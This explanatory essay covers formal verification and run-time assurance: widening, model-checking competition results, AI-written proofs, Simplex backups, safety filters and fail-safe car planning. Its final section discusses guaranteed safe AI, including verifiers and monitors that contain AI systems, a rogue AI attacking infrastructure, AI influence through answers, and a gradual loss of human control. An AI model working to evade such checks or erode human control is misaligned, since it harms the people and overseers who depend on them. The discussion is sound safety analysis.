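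### Reaching a fixed point by losing precision

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, instead tracks a simple description of the possible states, such as a range for each variable, and enlarges it until another pass through the program adds nothing. In Bradley's loop this would never end, because the range of x grows from [1, 1] to [1, 2], then [1, 3], and so on.

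*Widening* forces the calculation to stop by replacing any bound that is still moving with infinity. After one pass, the upper bounds of x and y have moved but the lower bounds haven't, so both ranges become "1 or more". The next pass gives "2 or more" for both, which lies inside the current ranges, so the program has reached a fixed point. This proves y ≥ 1 for all time without a counterexample or a solver.

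The lost precision can also make a proof fail. Suppose x starts at 0, and each step halves it and adds a disturbance of up to 1 in either direction. The true range grows from ±1 to ±1.5 to ±1.75, approaching ±2. Plain widening makes the range infinite, and further passes can't make it finite again, since half of an infinite range is still infinite. Many analysis programs therefore try a list of finite thresholds first. With a threshold of 10, the next range is ±(10/2 + 1) = ±6, which lies inside ±10, so the calculation stops with a finite range.

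The range ±10 is five times as wide as it needs to be, but it holds for any number of steps, whereas the tighter range ±1.75 holds only for the first three.

### Results from the hardware competition

The hardware model-checking competition, first held in 2007, is a good guide to what these methods can solve. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results for 11 teams. Each tool had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory per problem. The organisers had removed more than 5,000 problems that every participant could solve within 10 seconds. The table gives the winner of each category.

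| Category | Problems | Winner | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, circuits described as bits | 330 | rIC3 | 99 | 175 |
| Safety, circuits described as numbers | 330 | rIC3 | 97 | 170 |
| Safety, numbers and memory arrays | 310 | Pono | 55 | 110 |
| Liveness (something must eventually happen) | 264 | nuXmv | 107 | 113 |

Together, the tools left 86 of the 594 problems described as bits unsolved, along with 171 of the 640 described as numbers. Problems with memory arrays were especially hard, and the winner solved only just over half of them. So a finite state and an exact model make an unbounded proof possible in principle, but they don't guarantee that a program will find one in an hour.

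A bug in the tool can also make a claimed proof wrong. For circuits described as bits, the competition therefore requires a *certificate* with each proof, essentially an inductive invariant that a separate program can check. The checkers rejected 9 of 992 such certificates. Checking all the results in these categories took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours for solving the problems.

Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that the certificates were compact and took little computation to verify. The requirement to submit certificates, new in 2024, didn't deter developers. Froleyks and colleagues count nine participants that year, up from three in the previous edition.

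### Proofs written by AI

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one, and a wrong invariant fails the check, so it doesn't matter much who or what proposes it. This makes finding invariants well suited to AI models, which can write long proofs but also make mistakes.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team restated 239 of these tests as theorems. Each theorem states that, for every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without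 a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs fill about 180 million lines. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

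The 64 MB limit applies to the input, but a loop that reads 64 million bytes one at a time still runs 64 million times. That is far too many passes to write out separately, so the proof still needs induction. If the loop counts its position i up to the input's length n, a suitable invariant is that i lies between 0 and n. If the program stores i as a signed 32-bit number, an input larger than about 2 GB would make it overflow, as y did in Bradley's loop. The proof of a theorem limited to 64 MB doesn't have to handle that case, but the theorem gives no guarantee if it occurs.

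Each theorem also covers a single run that ends. A proof about a server that answers requests for years would need an invariant that holds after every request. The model of the computer has only one thread, a fixed amount of memory and no dynamically loaded code, and it leaves out hardware faults.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that they cover one-to-one messaging in a small test program and exclude key generation. To check that the specifications were strict enough, the team put two old bugs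 back into the code, and the agents proved that each bug violated a security theorem.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family much harder to model than the RISC-V used in Anthropic's project. All three projects verify compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

Errors can still enter through the unproved parts of a system. The blog kirancodes.me describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompression restores any data under 1 GB. An AI agent ran 105 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the program depends on, and a flaw in an archive reader that the proof did not cover.

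The proof checker can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers have since fixed it, and a project can recheck its existing proofs with the corrected version.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specification and model. For a physical system, the model is usually weaker than the specification.

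### What carries over to physical systems

Induction also works for physical systems, as the invariant sets in the previous section show. Learning from counterexamples works for them too, and Solanki and colleagues use it to retrain a neural network wherever a solver finds an error. Bounded model checking has a counterpart for systems that switch between modes, and the 2026 competition between reachability tools includes a category for it.

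A solver can check k steps of a circuit exactly because each unknown input is 0 or 1, and it can cover every combination without adding impossible ones. With continuous states and nonlinear motion, a program usually has to enclose the possible states at each step in a larger set, so a k-step check brings back the growth in uncertainty that induction was meant to avoid.

The guarantees of termination do not carry over to continuous sets either. A growing set of bit patterns must stop growing by the time it contains all of them, but a continuous set can keep changing forever by smaller and smaller amounts, like the earlier limits of 1.92, 1.85 and 1.79, which approach 1.5 without reaching it. The program then has to use a somewhat larger or smaller set that it can prove invariant, much as widening does.

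An invariant for a physical system also needs a margin for model error. Suppose that each addition in Bradley's loop could come out up to 0.1 too low. From x = 0 and y = 1, y could then fall to 0.9, so the conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 no longer form an invariant set. The stricter conditions x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 still form one, because both variables are at least 1.9 after the next step. They would tolerate errors of up to 1 in each addition. Both invariants prove the property for the exact program, so a search tool has no basis for selecting the one with the margin.

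## Verified backup controllers and short proof horizons

To prove that a set is invariant, an engineer has to know what the controller will do in every state of the set. This is often impossible for a large neural network, and retraining the network invalidates any proof. The *Simplex architecture* adds a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that hands control to the backup while recovery is still possible, so it requires no proof about the main controller.

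Lui Sha's group developed the idea in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early report. Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's 2001 version as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the approach for systems with learned parts, because realistic ones cannot yet be completely verified.

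The same idea works for ordinary software. A program can let a fast, unverified routine sort a list, check the result, and run a slow, verified routine if the result is wrong. But a car that has accelerated too close to a wall can't undo the last second, so a physical system has to check each command before carrying it out.

### The switching rule

Let S be a set that contains no unsafe states and is invariant under the backup controller. Let R(x, u) be an enclosure of all the states the system could be in at the next decision if it carries out command u from state x, over every allowed disturbance. The backup is certain to work only if it takes over inside S, which gives the rule:

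Carry out u if R(x, u) lies inside S. Otherwise, use the backup.

If the system moves continuously, the check must also rule out unsafe states between decisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the version without disturbances, in which R is a single state.

Consider again the system x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with x between −2 and 2, inputs of up to 0.4 and disturbances of up to 0.1. Suppose the backup applies −0.7·x, capped at 0.4 in either direction. This backup keeps x in the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the largest control-invariant set found earlier. The main controller's command passes if

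|1.2·x + u| + 0.1 ≤ 1.5

At x = 1, any command up to 0.2 passes. At x = 1.3, the command must be −0.16 or lower, and at x = 1.5 only −0.4 passes, which is the command the backup would give. Waiting until x is close to 2 would be too late, because from x = 1.6 the worst disturbances push the state past 2 in nine steps, even with the backup correcting at full strength.

The rule becomes stricter when the switch decides less often or the sensor is less accurate. If the switch decides only every second step and holds the command in between, the largest permitted command at x = 1 falls from 0.2 to −0.07. If it decides at every step but the sensor can be off by 0.1, the largest permitted command at a reading of 1 is 0.08.

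### How short checks add up to an unlimited guarantee

The proof is by induction. Suppose the state is in S at one decision. If the main controller's command passes the check, every possible next state is in S. If the command fails, the backup acts and keeps the state in S, because S is invariant under the backup. Either way, the state is in S at the next decision. Each prediction covers a single decision period, after which a new measurement replaces it.

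The guarantee has five premises:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system starts in S | The main controller takes over when the car is already too close to an obstacle |
| The backup keeps the system in S | Worn brakes are weaker than the proof assumes |
| The model and the state estimate are sound | The wheels slip, and the model leaves this out |
| The check finishes in time | Another program is using the processor |
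| The switch works | One crash stops both the main controller and the switch |

The timing premise is easier to meet if the backup takes over whenever no answer arrives by the deadline. Hobbs and colleagues ask how the switch itself can be checked. One approach is to keep its logic simple enough to verify. Engineers can also prove each component correct under stated assumptions, then show that the other components satisfy those assumptions.

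All five premises have to hold for as long as the system runs. If one of them fails at one decision in a million, a system that makes 20 decisions per second loses its guarantee about once every 14 hours, although not every lapse would cause an accident.

### Checking a backup path at run time

A large invariant set can be hard to compute, but small ones are often obvious, such as a car standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A program can therefore simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state and check that it reaches such a set safely.

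The horizon is then the time the backup needs to reach the small set, plus one decision period. The earlier car, travelling at 20 m/s, takes 4 s to brake. With disturbances, the program has to enclose every possible path, so the enclosure can widen again, but only for a few seconds.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this approach to avoid verifying the backup controller as well. At each decision:

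1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a list of commands that starts with it.
3. A checker accepts the list only if it keeps the system safe and repeating its last command for ever is also safe.
4. An accepted list replaces the one in storage. If the checker rejects the list or runs out of time, it keeps the old one.
5. The system carries out the first command in storage and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.

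The induction is now about the stored list. If a list is safe for all time, what remains of it after one step is also safe for all time. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, as long as it starts with a safe list and the checker is correct.

A checker that rejected every list would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the main controller keeps control. It requires that each of the main controller's commands leave a safe continuation, that the backup find a safe list whenever one exists, and that the checker accept every safe list.

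The tests used simulated robots that swapped places across a circle. With 12 robots, the checker rejected ten proposals, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot scenario with 28 state variables, computing bounds on the possible states took about 1.5 ms with sensor errors and 2 ms with disturbances. But the lists in these tests end with the robots coasting apart. If disturbances continue indefinitely, coasting robots could still drift into each other, so a guarantee with no time limit would need a different ending, such as a controlled stop.

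In another test, simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, and the checker required a separation of 1,500 ft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made much larger detours than necessary. The checker used single simulations without disturbances, so these results don't cover wind or model error. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, one processor can simulate 15 aircraft about 7 seconds ahead within the two-second decision period. A longer backup path would need faster code or more processors.

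### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it, while a *predictive safety filter* can also adjust it. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches for a plan of N steps that ends in a known safe set and whose first input is as close as possible to the one proposed. If there is no such plan, it tries N − 1 steps. With a perfect model, this shorter plan always exists because the rest of the previous plan is still valid. After N failures in a row, the system has reached the safe set, where a simple controller takes over.

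To allow for model error, the filter tightens the limits more at each later step of the plan. At step i, it removes the fraction

ε·(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ, which is below 1, describes how quickly feedback can reduce a deviation. In a test on a simulated pendulum, ρ was 0.99 and ε was 0.02. The margin is therefore 2 per cent after one step and 38 per cent after the 20 steps of the plan. A plan of 58 steps would have no room left.

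The learning program had to swing the pendulum upright without overshooting by more than 5°. It succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 s of experience, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that such a filter keeps a system safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. But they chose the pendulum's margin using sampled simulations, so the test doesn't establish a guaranteed bound.

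In later work, Wabersich and Zeilinger (*Predictive control barrier functions*, 2021) note that even small departures from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the filter works.

### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

A self-driving car's planner usually plans for what other drivers are most likely to do, so few of its plans pass a worst-case check covering several seconds of driving.

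Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, verify only the start of each plan. They find the *time-to-react*, the last moment when a safe escape still exists, and attach an emergency manoeuvre at that point. The manoeuvre must avoid other road users whatever legal movements they make, and end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

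Suppose the planner produces a six-second plan, and a safe emergency manoeuvre exists for the first 1.5 s. The car may follow the plan for 1.5 s and must then begin the manoeuvre, unless it has verified a new plan by then. If it verifies a new plan every time, it never carries out the manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff call for replanning at least 20 times a second, which leaves at most 50 ms for each plan and its check.

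The method was tested on a BMW 7-series car, including with random steering and acceleration commands. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), a car carried out only safe trajectories in traffic scenarios recorded in cities, even when its planner ignored all other road users.

The guarantee is *legal safety*, meaning the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view.

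| Method | Safe fallback | What happens when a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | a controller verified in advance | the backup takes over |
| Black-box Simplex | a stored list of commands, checked at run time | the system continues with the stored list |
| Predictive safety filter | a plan that ends in a known safe set | the program adjusts the command or shortens the plan |
| Fail-safe planning | an emergency manoeuvre attached to each plan | the car continues with its last verified plan |

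### Use in aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this as an example of Simplex with a human as the unverified main controller. The backup has only one manoeuvre, and the system predicts the path the aircraft would take during that manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map.

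The design ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not act during landing or refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a component it depends on has failed, so it gives no protection at those times. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study to set the timing, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers counted a recovery as unobtrusive if it started less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. Errors in the map, the model and the timing have to fit within that margin.

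An aircraft with several backup controllers also needs a rule for conflicts between them. In one experimental design, an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area avoids the ground first, even if it then crosses the boundary.

In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure is this rare, an aircraft would have to fly about 3 billion hours without one. A verified backup offers another way to certify an aircraft. By 2022, the standards organisation ASTM had published F3269, its first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. The first version was based on Simplex, and the second also allowed for filters that adjust commands.

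### When the model leaves something out

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* tests Simplex on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The switch makes a decision every 0.05 s. To simulate a fault, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough, and the largest deviation was 0.98 m. Later tests used a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot. The table combines the results for circular paths. For the real robot, it covers three backup designs and three curvatures.

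| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, simulator | Largest deviation, real robot | Interventions, real robot | Violations, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The proof's model left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the robot could leave the safe set even after a command had passed the check. Looking further ahead makes the switch act earlier, which leaves a margin for these errors. But the researchers found this margin by trial and error, so the success at 0.75 s is an experimental result and does not prove that the real robot is safe. They suggest adding the missing effects to the model and repeating the verification.

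The robot also drove on a city test track, controlled by a neural network that imitated a human driver. Over three runs, the backup intervened three times, for at most 1.05 s, and the largest deviation was 0.41 m. The lookahead in these runs was 0.6 s, shorter than the only setting that had prevented every violation on the circular paths.

Over 81,749 decisions on the circular paths, the switch took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, well within the 50 ms available. But the longest measured time isn't a guaranteed limit, and the researchers call for a formal timing analysis.

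### Small safe sets and unsafe stopping places

A small safe set makes the backup intervene often. The simulated delivery robot was allowed to deviate from its path by up to 1 m, but the switch handed over control at an average deviation of 0.41 m when it used only the slower of two backups, and 0.39 m when it used only the faster one. Some early handovers were necessary because the robot was heading away from the path, but others may have happened because the estimate of the safe set was cautious.

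Using both backups raised the average to 0.44 m, because a command could pass if either backup could recover from it. The program also requires the backup to handle only upcoming curves, rather than every curve the robot might meet. The drawback is the advance computation, which took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop.

The final state of a backup manoeuvre can be dangerous too. A proof that counts every standstill as safe would allow a car to stop on a level crossing, where a train could hit it. Pek and Althoff therefore give a standstill in a dedicated area as an example of a safe final state. If the next such area is far away, the backup manoeuvre takes longer, and the car has to predict other traffic over that longer period.

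### Repeated switching

Near the edge of S, the main controller may push the system outwards and the backup may push it back in, so control switches between them at almost every decision. This is called *chattering*. The induction still holds because it covers each period separately, but chattering can wear out actuators, and a worn actuator may no longer match the model.

One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the state is well inside S. In the numerical example, the backup could take over near 1.5 and return control only below 1. Auto GCAS similarly holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

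Hobbs and colleagues say that filters that gradually adjust commands eliminate chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* disagrees, because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn a filter's safety limits on and off.

Switching between backups carries its own risk. All three violations at a look-ahead of 0.5 s occurred in the design with two backups, and the researchers trace them to switches directly to the faster backup during a recovery.

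### Faults shared with the main controller

If the main controller, the switch and the backup all use images from the same camera, none of them will react to a pedestrian the camera misses. The switching rule still gives the right answer for the state it receives, but that state omits the pedestrian.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that running copies of the same component doesn't protect against design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. Suppose the main controller and the backup each fail once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the main controller's failures come from a cause that also disables the backup, both fail together about once in 10,000 hours. Making the backup more reliable would then help little unless it also removed the common cause.

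Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one of them can't stop the checker. Separate hardware doesn't protect against wrong data. To detect such data, Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitoring for missing signals and implausible values. If the navigation system fails without warning, for example, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

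## Whether short guarantees can cover slow harms from AI systems

A backup controller can keep a car safe indefinitely with checks that look only a few seconds ahead, because a crash follows within seconds of the last chance to prevent it by braking. Some harms from AI systems would take months or years to appear, and the last chance to prevent them may pass long before anyone notices a problem.

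### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They propose guarantees with three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the outside world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
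- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand how the AI produced it. In one example, an AI proposes DNA sequences and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. A laboratory may make a sequence only if its risk is provably below a set limit.

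Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can give guarantees over long horizons, because the situations an AI system encounters will differ increasingly from those tested, partly because of AI itself. They suggest that the world model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check them all. This treats people as disturbances, so the set of reachable states could become very wide over a long horizon.

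"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the safety specification. It also suggests deploying an AI system for a limited period, then verifying it again or moving it to a safe mode, because a shorter period is easier to verify. These ideas are in tension, since limiting how long an AI acts doesn't limit how long its effects last. For example, an AI that runs a factory for one day could release a chemical that takes ten years to reach the drinking water.

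A proof that covers one day would miss a harm that builds up over years, and a proof that covers ten years would have to account for ten years of growing worst-case uncertainty. The one-day proof is enough only if it shows that the day ends in a state from which a backup can keep the system safe from then on. Tube-based planning uses a terminal set for the same purpose.

### The dispute over short horizons

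In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that such proofs would apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and at best "over short periods of time". One example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified the onboard software but not the physical process of landing. Dickson doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, and is even more sceptical about proofs that people won't lose control of AI.

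Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes these objections and replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it may guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its value.

Ammann also considers short guarantees useful, because the verifier only has to prove that the system stays *recoverable*, meaning that a simpler backup controller can still return it to a safe course. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the AI will behave safely for ever. Ammann's example is black-box Simplex, with a look-ahead of at least two steps. A monitor would also compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to the backup if they disagreed.

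This defence has a limited scope. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. It is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on the actions of individual people.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, responded that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the proposal is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound enclosures of the real world could be narrow enough to be useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that the proposal only moves the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show matches reality.

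Hatfield-Dodds also thinks monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because every guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can catch some violations of them. But a monitor reacts only to differences that show up in the data, and those caused by a slow harm may show up too late.

### What recoverability has to include

A short guarantee of recoverability covers a slow harm if three conditions hold:

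1. The world model includes the harm and the process that leads to it.
2. The check rejects every state beyond the point of no return, even if the harm itself is still years away.
3. From every state that the check accepts, a backup can still stop or reverse the process.

Suppose an AI runs a lakeside farm that grows a non-native water plant. Up to 1 tonne can escape into the lake each day, and the plants already there grow by 2 per cent per day. At 100 tonnes, the lake's ecosystem collapses. If the farm closes, nothing more escapes and a crew can remove 0.5 tonnes per day.

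Above 25 tonnes, the plants grow faster than the crew can remove them, so 25 tonnes is the point of no return. Starting from 26 tonnes with the crew at work, the collapse comes about 218 days later. A 30-day prediction of the cleanup would end below 27 tonnes, so it would pass a check that only tests for 100 tonnes.

A check that keeps the total at or below 25 tonnes protects the lake indefinitely, even though it covers only the next day. At 24 tonnes, for example, growth alone brings the total to 24.48, so the farm may open only if the AI can limit that day's escapes to 0.52 tonnes.

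If the model leaves out the escaped plants, every check passes until the lake collapses. If there is no crew, the collapse can't be prevented after the first escape. Slow measurements can also defeat the check. If the lake starts empty, the worst-case total passes 25 tonnes on day 21, so when survey results take 30 days to arrive, a sound checker has to close the farm before it receives any.

### A power grid

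A power grid can meet all three conditions. Voltage, frequency and line temperature follow well-known physical laws. Demand depends on people, but the choices of a million households largely average out. If each household's demand had a standard deviation equal to its mean, and all varied independently, the standard deviation of the total would be 0.1 per cent of its mean. The model needs a separate bound on the effects of shared causes, such as a heatwave.

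A blackout often becomes unavoidable within seconds or minutes of a fault, so short predictions can find that point. The backup can disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid.

To cover slow harms, a short guarantee needs a variable that tracks accumulated damage. Suppose a transformer lasts 200,000 hours at its normal temperature, but an AI controller runs it hot because that is more profitable, and it wears out ten times as fast. Hourly temperature limits may allow this, yet the transformer fails after 20,000 hours, a little over two years. If the model tracks wear, the check can require enough remaining life to last until a replacement arrives. If delivery takes one year and a backup controller returns the transformer to its normal temperature, the required remaining life is 8,760 hours.

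The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the controls. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), David Dalrymple points out that power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. If an attacker disables both the main controller and the backup, there is no longer any basis for assuming the system can recover.

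### A released pathogen

A pathogen that spreads between people is like the water plant without a cleanup crew. Its release may be the point of no return, weeks before the first diagnosis, and no controller can recall the pathogen afterwards. A check therefore has to come before release, preferably before a laboratory makes the pathogen.

The difficulty is then to recognise a dangerous sequence. Hatfield-Dodds says proving DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes a narrower test, which compares every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair can let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect a human. Because the test over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

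Such a test wouldn't cover a virus that destroys crops. It would also have to allow for mutations, since a virus that can't enter human cells when it leaves the laboratory may have descendants that can.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, suggests a scheme that doesn't need the prediction. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesis machine would refuse all others. "This machine has never made an unlisted sequence" is an invariant, so checking each order against the list maintains it indefinitely. But the proof relies on the board's judgement, and it doesn't cover other machines or what someone might assemble from approved fragments.

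Ammann also suggests creating the missing backup by preparing antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein in advance. Laboratories would refuse to make any protein for which no antibody was possible, and a monitoring network would look for these threats in the environment. Ammann acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities. The backup would also have to work faster than the outbreak spread, so recoverability would depend on how quickly hospitals could detect the pathogen and produce the antibodies.

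### A gradual loss of human control

All three conditions are in doubt when people slowly lose control over AI systems. There are no established equations for how much control a society has, and no one knows where the point of no return lies. The backup is the people and institutions that can take over from the AI, and the same loss of control may weaken them.

Suppose a water company relies on an AI controller, and each month the company loses 2 per cent of its employees who can run the plant by hand. A monthly check that allows a loss of up to 5 per cent since the previous month passes every time, yet only 30 per cent of these employees remain after five years. A check that requires at least half of the original number fails in month 35. A short horizon is enough here as long as the check uses a fixed limit instead of comparing each month with the previous one.

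Engineers can turn some other parts of human control into fixed limits too, such as requiring a shutdown switch to pass a weekly test. But these limits are proxies, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. For example, the water company could keep enough qualified employees on its payroll while they lost the practice they would need in an emergency.

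An AI can also influence people through its answers. Ammann would require a proof that an answer is the only correct one, which leaves the AI a choice between giving it and refusing. The AI therefore controls at most one bit of information per answer, but at 1,000 answers per day this adds up to as many as 365,000 bits per year, or about 46 kilobytes. A commenter who explored such a limit noted that nobody yet knows how many bits are safe.

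Ammann doesn't present guaranteed safe AI as a complete answer to this threat. The approach aims to contain powerful systems while still getting useful work from them, and to use verified software and hardware to make infrastructure harder for a rogue AI to attack. These measures could remove some routes to a loss of control, but they wouldn't stop people from handing over control voluntarily.

### How small failure probabilities add up

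Many guarantees allow a small probability of failure, and the total risk grows each time an operator renews them. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should remain safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failure each hour, independent of the other hours. Ten years contain 87,600 hours, so the probability of at least one failure is

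1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁸⁷⁶⁰⁰ = 8.4 per cent

The table shows how this changes with the hourly rate and the number of systems.

| Chance of failure per hour | One system, one year | One system, ten years | 100 systems, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.87% | 8.4% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0088% | 0.088% | 8.4% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00088% | 0.0088% | 0.87% |

The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the hourly chances, which is 8.76 per cent for one system over ten years. This limit holds however the failures are related, and assuming they are independent changes it little. A shared flaw can make the chance of at least one failure lower, but then many systems may fail together.

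Shorter guarantees don't help unless the probability of failure in each period falls as the period gets shorter. A guarantee that holds with 99.9 per cent probability and needs renewal every month has an 11 per cent chance of failing within ten years. If it holds with the same probability but needs renewal every week, the chance is 41 per cent.

The hourly failure rate may also rise as the world changes and the model becomes less accurate. If it starts at one in a million and doubles every year, a failure within ten years is almost certain. Regular verification can prevent this only if it tests the model against new data, because repeating the old proof with the old assumptions gives the same result.

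A backup that can undo a failure reduces the total risk. If the backup fails independently in one of every 1,000 emergencies, the ten-year risk for a single system falls from 8.4 per cent to about 0.009 per cent. A backup may be unable to undo the release of a pathogen, so the first check has to achieve the low failure rate by itself. As with aircraft, testing can hardly confirm such a rate. To show even a rate of one failure per million hours with 95 per cent confidence, a single system would have to run for about 342 years without failing.

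### What stronger AI provers change

AI systems have already written proofs about compiled software that would once have taken experts years. Better provers could also find invariant sets that people have missed. In the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving stability directly may be infeasible, but an AI could train a second network as a certificate that a small trusted program can check.

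None of this narrows the real range of possible futures, because another driver may still brake or speed up however good the prover is. A prover can remove excess from the enclosure, and an AI can help build a better model, but in an expansive system even large gains in accuracy extend the horizon only a little.

AI may help more by redesigning the system than by improving the proof. In the lake example, a better proof could not raise the point of no return, but a crew that could remove 1 tonne per day instead of 0.5 would raise it from 25 tonnes to 50.

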